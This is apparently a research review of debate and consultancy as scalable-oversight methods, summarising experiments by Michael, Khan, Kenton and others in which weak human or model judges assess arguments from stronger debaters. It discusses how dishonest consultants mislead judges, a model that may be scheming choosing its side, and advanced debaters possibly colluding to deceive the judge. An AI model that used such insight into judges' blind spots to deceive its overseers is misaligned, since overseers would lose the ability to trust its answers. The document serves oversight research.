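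The paper's summary compares the judge's 88.9% accuracy with a committed liar to its 59.4% accuracy on random pixels. This overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge chose between two digits in the first case and among ten in the second. The uncommitted liar gives a fairer comparison, since the judge then also chooses among ten. Debate still raises accuracy from 59.4% to 74.4% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 59.7% with four, even though an opponent picks half of the pixels.

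Any format in which debaters state their answers before they argue includes this commitment, whoever picks the answers.

### People as debaters

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used people as both debaters and judges. Of the 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The debaters argued over hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that the judge hadn't read. Each question had four answer options. The researchers kept the correct answer and the wrong answer that earlier readers had most often called the best distractor, then randomly assigned one to each debater.

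The strong distractor makes this a better test of truth-telling than a random wrong option would, because a debater who could choose their answer would look for the lie most likely to win. However, the wrong option that most tempts a reader may not be the hardest to refute in a debate.

The judge stated a probability for each answer before the debate and after every round, and the debaters could see it. Because the stories were fictional and unfamiliar, the judge started between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. Each speech could have up to 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotes from the story, and software marked the genuine quotes. After each round, the judge either stopped or paid a small charge to continue. The judge's score was

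log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Apart from the charge, this is the logarithmic scoring rule, so judges did best by reporting what they believed. A judge who stopped immediately at 50% scored −1. One who continued three times and ended at 90% for the correct answer scored about −0.30.

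Each debater's score was the logarithm of the judge's final probability for their answer. This scoring rule gives both debaters a reason to keep the judge uncertain.

Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask questions. The assigned answer was wrong half the time. They also ran both set-ups with the language model GPT-4 in place of the human experts, but kept human judges.

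| | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds | Bits of information per round | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Debate between people** | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.09 | −0.89 |
| **Consultancy with a person** | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.01 | −1.24 |
| **Debate between GPT-4 copies** | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.00 | −1.20 |
| **Consultancy with GPT-4** | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.01 | −1.16 |

A judge who moves from 50% to certainty about the correct answer gains one bit. Judges lost 0.05 for each round they continued, and the average round improved their score enough to offset this only in debates between people. In the other set-ups, judges would have scored better by stopping immediately at 50%, even though they picked the right answer about three times out of four.

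The 10-point gap between human debate and human consultancy is only moderately strong evidence (*p* = 0.04). The researchers added consultancy partway through the study, and the group of debaters changed over the months, although the researchers ran further checks to allow for this.

GPT-4 lied badly, so its results are weak evidence about capable liars. Human consultants with the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 had the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it had the correct one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can spot a clumsy lie, but a judge who hears an honest consultant can never rule out a lie they haven't found.

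The two set-ups also failed in different ways. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the true answer had overlooked useful evidence. In a third of the failed debates, the judge stopped after one round or just after changing sides, which left no time for a reply. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues expect more skilled experts to overlook less evidence in debates but to make the consultancy problem worse. More skill would also help dishonest debaters, though, and these percentages come from only about 25 failed debates and 25 failed consultancies.

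The judges were honest in the sense used here, since their scores depended only on picking the correct answer. They usually turned against a debater caught in an obvious lie, although the researchers hadn't told them to punish lies heavily. In at least one debate, the debater defending the true answer lied because they thought it would help them win.

### Language models as debaters

GPT-4's weak performance left open whether better model debaters would help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues used questions from the same collection, and again paired the correct answer with the best distractor and assigned the sides. Their main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model chose the one it rated most likely to persuade the judge. The judge saw three rounds of argument but not the story.

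| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| **No help** | 48% | 60% |
| **Consultancy** | 54% | 78% |
| **Debate** | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story reached 92.5% accuracy, so debate closed more than half of the accuracy gap between a judge with no knowledge of the story and one with the full text. The human judges' confidence also helped identify correct answers. When the researchers discarded every judgement made with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and 94% of the remaining answers were right.

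Khan and colleagues also built 20 debaters of varying skill from four language models. They measured a debater's skill by how often a judge preferred its answer, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Every model was more persuasive when it defended the truth, and this advantage grew with skill. As a result, debates between more persuasive models led to more accurate verdicts, but more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. The researchers suggest that ordinary training for honesty had left the models poor at defending false answers, so selecting for persuasiveness improved their arguments for false answers more than their arguments for true ones.

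The rising accuracy in debate is encouraging for anyone planning to train debaters on the verdict, but choosing the best of 16 arguments is a much weaker search for successful lies than a long training run.

The checked quotes may also explain much of the true side's advantage. Kenton and colleagues (2024) point to results from these experiments suggesting that judges did better with the quotes alone than with both quotes and arguments. Extra rounds didn't help either. The true side may therefore have won mainly because the story contained better quotes for it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without checked quotes, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer is correct.

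### Debate on nine sets of questions

Kenton and colleagues ran debates on 128 two-option questions from each of nine sets to find out whether debate helps when the debaters have no text that the judge lacks. Gemini Pro 1.5 was both the debater and the consultant.

| Type of task | Question sets | What the debaters have that the judge lacks |
|---|---|---|
| **With an article** | Stories (QuALITY), Wikipedia articles (BoolQ), graduate-level science with an expert's explanation (GPQA-extractive) | The text |
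| **Closed** | General knowledge (MMLU), school maths (GSM8KQA), logic (PrOntoQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) | Only greater ability, if the judge is a weaker model |
| **With images** | University-level questions (MMMU) | Nothing, since the judge was the same model |

Consultants defended the correct answer once and the wrong answer once on each question. Judges reached more accurate verdicts with debate than with consultancy across the tasks. But Kenton and colleagues point out that consultancy is easy to beat when half the consultants argue for the wrong answer. They consider the judge's unaided accuracy a more demanding comparison, and its result depended on the judge.

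| Judge | Tasks with an article: debate compared with no help | Closed tasks: debate compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 7B, the weakest** | No better | Worse |
| **GPT-3.5** | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| **Gemini Pro 1.0** | Better | No clear difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| **Gemini Pro 1.5, same as the debaters** | Better | Worse |

Even on the tasks with an article, judges did best when they could read it themselves. On closed tasks, the results for the two mid-strength judges are the most informative, because Gemma 7B may be too weak to follow a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 knows as much as the debaters. Debate helped the two mid-strength judges slightly or not at all.

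Kenton and colleagues compared five debaters in one-round debates, and all of them were still more persuasive when defending the correct answer. On tasks with an article, this advantage seemed to grow slightly with the debater's skill, as in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, but on closed tasks there was no clear trend. Cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. This is weak evidence against the theory, which relies on replies to expose lies, although debaters trained to win might use them better.

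Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates on closed tasks that their strongest judge had got wrong. The judge made a logical error in 11 of the 12 debates about logic, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. In 6 of the 12 debates about common misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. A debater who finds the flaw can therefore still lose if the judge can't follow the explanation. When answers are assigned, the honest debater also can't avoid an ambiguity by giving a more careful answer.

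### Letting the model pick its side

A real AI system wouldn't defend a wrong answer half the time. Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) proposes letting the consultant choose what to argue for, even if it may be scheming against its developers, provided it is trained to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. Kenton and colleagues tested a version of this alongside open debate, in which they call the debater that argues for its preferred answer the protagonist.

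Kenton and colleagues ran no new conversations for this comparison. Gemini Pro 1.5 had already answered each question directly, which showed its preference. For open consultancy, they kept only the consultations in which the model had defended its preferred answer. For open debate, they kept the existing debates and labelled the debater with the preferred answer as the protagonist. The model preferred the correct answer on 88% of questions with an article, 84% of closed questions and 71% of questions with images.

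Relabelling a debate can't change its verdict, so the judge is as accurate in open debate as in assigned debate. Open consultancy, by contrast, drops most of the consultations in which the consultant defends a false answer, which makes it look much better than assigned consultancy. On tasks with an article, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, while weaker judges did better in open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues revised their charts of these results after a comment from Roger led them to look for bugs, and the revision mainly raised the accuracy for open consultancy.

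The comparison changes when the questions are split by whether the model preferred the correct answer. In open consultancy, judges agreed with the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so they were usually wrong when it was. Judges in open debate were somewhat less accurate than those in open consultancy when the protagonist was right, but much more accurate when it was wrong.

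A consultant can seem helpful to a judge who can't tell truth from falsehood. In an invented example, a model prefers the right answer on 84% of questions. As a consultant, it convinces the judge 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. In debates, the judge picks the true answer 80% of the time when the protagonist is right and 60% when the protagonist is wrong.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
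|---|---|---|
| **Judge's accuracy when the model is right** | 90% | 80% |
| **Judge's accuracy when the model is wrong** | 10% | 60% |
| **Overall accuracy, assigned answers** | 50% | 77% |
| **Overall accuracy, the model's preferred answers** | 77% | 77% |
| **Questions on which the judge accepts the model's mistake** | 14% | 6% |

The consultant's overall accuracy rises from 50% to 77% only because the model could already answer most of the questions correctly. A judge who always agreed with the model would be right 84% of the time. Always agreeing may be the best policy for a user who wants one answer now, but it is worthless as a training signal because it rewards the model's mistakes as much as its correct answers.

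The debate figures also show what a protagonist would gain by switching answers. When the protagonist is wrong, its opponent has the true answer and wins 60% of the time. A protagonist free to choose would therefore do better to switch to the true answer, and the entry in the table *M* is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the true side won only 40% of those debates, both debaters would have a reason to give the false answer, even though the judge's overall accuracy would fall only from 77% to 74%. A truth-telling equilibrium therefore depends most on the few questions that the model currently gets wrong.

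Questions on which a consultant chooses the wrong answer are likely to be harder than average. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were less accurate when a consultant defended a wrong answer it had chosen than when it defended one it had been assigned. They suggest this is because a consultant with an assigned answer also defends falsehoods on easy questions, where the judge can more easily catch them.

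### Measuring the reward for truth

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) runs each set-up twice on a question, once with the AI arguing for the correct answer and once with it arguing for a wrong one, and computes the difference in the AI's score. An AI's free choice of side depends on this difference. The questions are 100 school maths problems with generated wrong answers, and the judge, GPT-4o mini, is weaker than most of the models that argue.

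The same difference can be calculated from the accuracy figures in earlier studies, as long as the AI defends the right and wrong answers equally often. Suppose a consultant convinces the judge in a share *r* of cases when it defends the right answer and a share *f* when it defends the wrong one. The judge's accuracy is then (*r* + 1 − *f*)/2, so the gain from defending the truth, *r* − *f*, is twice the accuracy minus 1. For debates, the same formula gives the average entry in *M*.

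| Study and judge | Gain from the truth in consultancy | Gain from the truth in debate |
|---|---|---|
| **Michael and colleagues, human experts and judges** | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| **Khan and colleagues, model judge** | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| **Khan and colleagues, human judges** | 0.56 | 0.76 |

All these gains are positive, so on the average question a model would do better by choosing the truth, even without an opponent. But the gain is larger in debate, especially with a model judge, and a larger gain is less likely to disappear on hard questions or after the model learns to lie more persuasively.

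In related comments on the work of Kenton and colleagues, Roger described open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, but not to correct the model when its belief is wrong. He most wanted to know whether a consultant trained to be convincing would keep arguing for what it believes or learn to defend whatever is easier to argue for. He also suggested giving the model a slight extra reward for bad answers, to check whether the tendency towards honesty is strong or the first result was just luck.

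The 2026 training runs by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues partly answer him, since rewards from the judge overrode the instruction to give wrong answers. But that instruction was given in the prompt, and following it earned no separate reward.

### Where these findings stand in 2026

Debate's advantage over assigned consultancy has held up, but later papers state more carefully the condition under which it was found. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the finding as one about consultants who have the wrong answer half the time, and its own method uses a single model because a user typically reviews one model's answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) likewise studies people who, alone or with some simple form of help, face a consultant that has chosen its own answer.

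Whether debate beats a judge working alone depends on the judge. Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with a total of 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models, using questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries that call for expert knowledge. People benefited from the debates, and less confident people benefited more. For weaker language models, debate significantly improved accuracy in some cases and reduced it in others. These findings fit the mixed results from 2024 on closed tasks. Experiments with model judges may therefore underestimate how much debate would help people.

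*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) followed the debate set-up of Kenton and colleagues, using questions about common misconceptions. Judges with greater general ability performed better. The debaters' success rate stayed constant as their ability rose, as expected when both sides improve together. The paper warns that its set-up assumes that the debaters oppose each other, whereas advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

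Elasky and colleagues found that debate between a proposer and a critic helped a weak judge more than consultancy did when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust.

Two of the model pairings met neither condition, and debate had no effect there. Once a critic joined in, the judges in those pairings checked the solution less often, by tens of percentage points. This suggests a simple test the designer can run before training, measuring whether the critic is better than the judge on problems with known answers and whether the judge still does its own checking after reading a criticism. Most of the benefit in these experiments came from a single independent criticism. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, just as extra rounds had made none in 2024.

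Debate may not always be the best way to help a weak judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares it with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two models, the cooperative procedure improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but reduced those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The paper suggests that weak judges find a consensus easier to check than a debate between skilled opponents, while stronger judges learn from the debate.

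That comparison covers only one pair of models, and neither was trained on the outcome. After such training, models that share a reward might not point out each other's errors, so the result doesn't directly apply to trained models.

### Answers in free text

None of these experiments trains both debaters to choose their answers, so they cannot show whether debaters who are free to write any answer would converge on true ones. As of 2024, Kenton and colleagues had not tried the simpler case in which two debaters choose freely between two given options. The solver in the 2026 training runs wrote its own answers and became more accurate, but no opponent wrote another answer to the same question.

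The two-option results are encouraging for debates limited to two answers. If the true answer usually beats the best distractor, debaters choosing between them have a reason to pick the truth. In free-response debates, they lose that reason if even one untested false answer beats the truth.

Free text also changes what counts as a true answer. Judges in the study by Michael and colleagues tried to pick the option that the question's author had marked as correct, so when a question was ambiguous, the debaters argued partly about what the author meant. A real user's question has no answer key, and the user's needs may depend on their situation, their reasons for asking and their values. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters might have to question the user before committing to an answer, but they warn that a debater could use those questions to steer the user towards a reading of the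 problem that isn't in the user's interest.

A direct test would train two debaters to write answers to questions whose correct answers the researchers know and the judge doesn't. The main result would be how often the opening answers are true over the course of training, which the researchers could measure without the verdicts. They could run the test with two options, ten options and free text, letting the debaters choose their answers every time. This would separate the effect of the number of answers from the effect of the choice. Each version could include Roger's small reward for bad answers. If true answers remained the most common with two options but not with free text, the likely cause would be the extra room to search for a successful lie.
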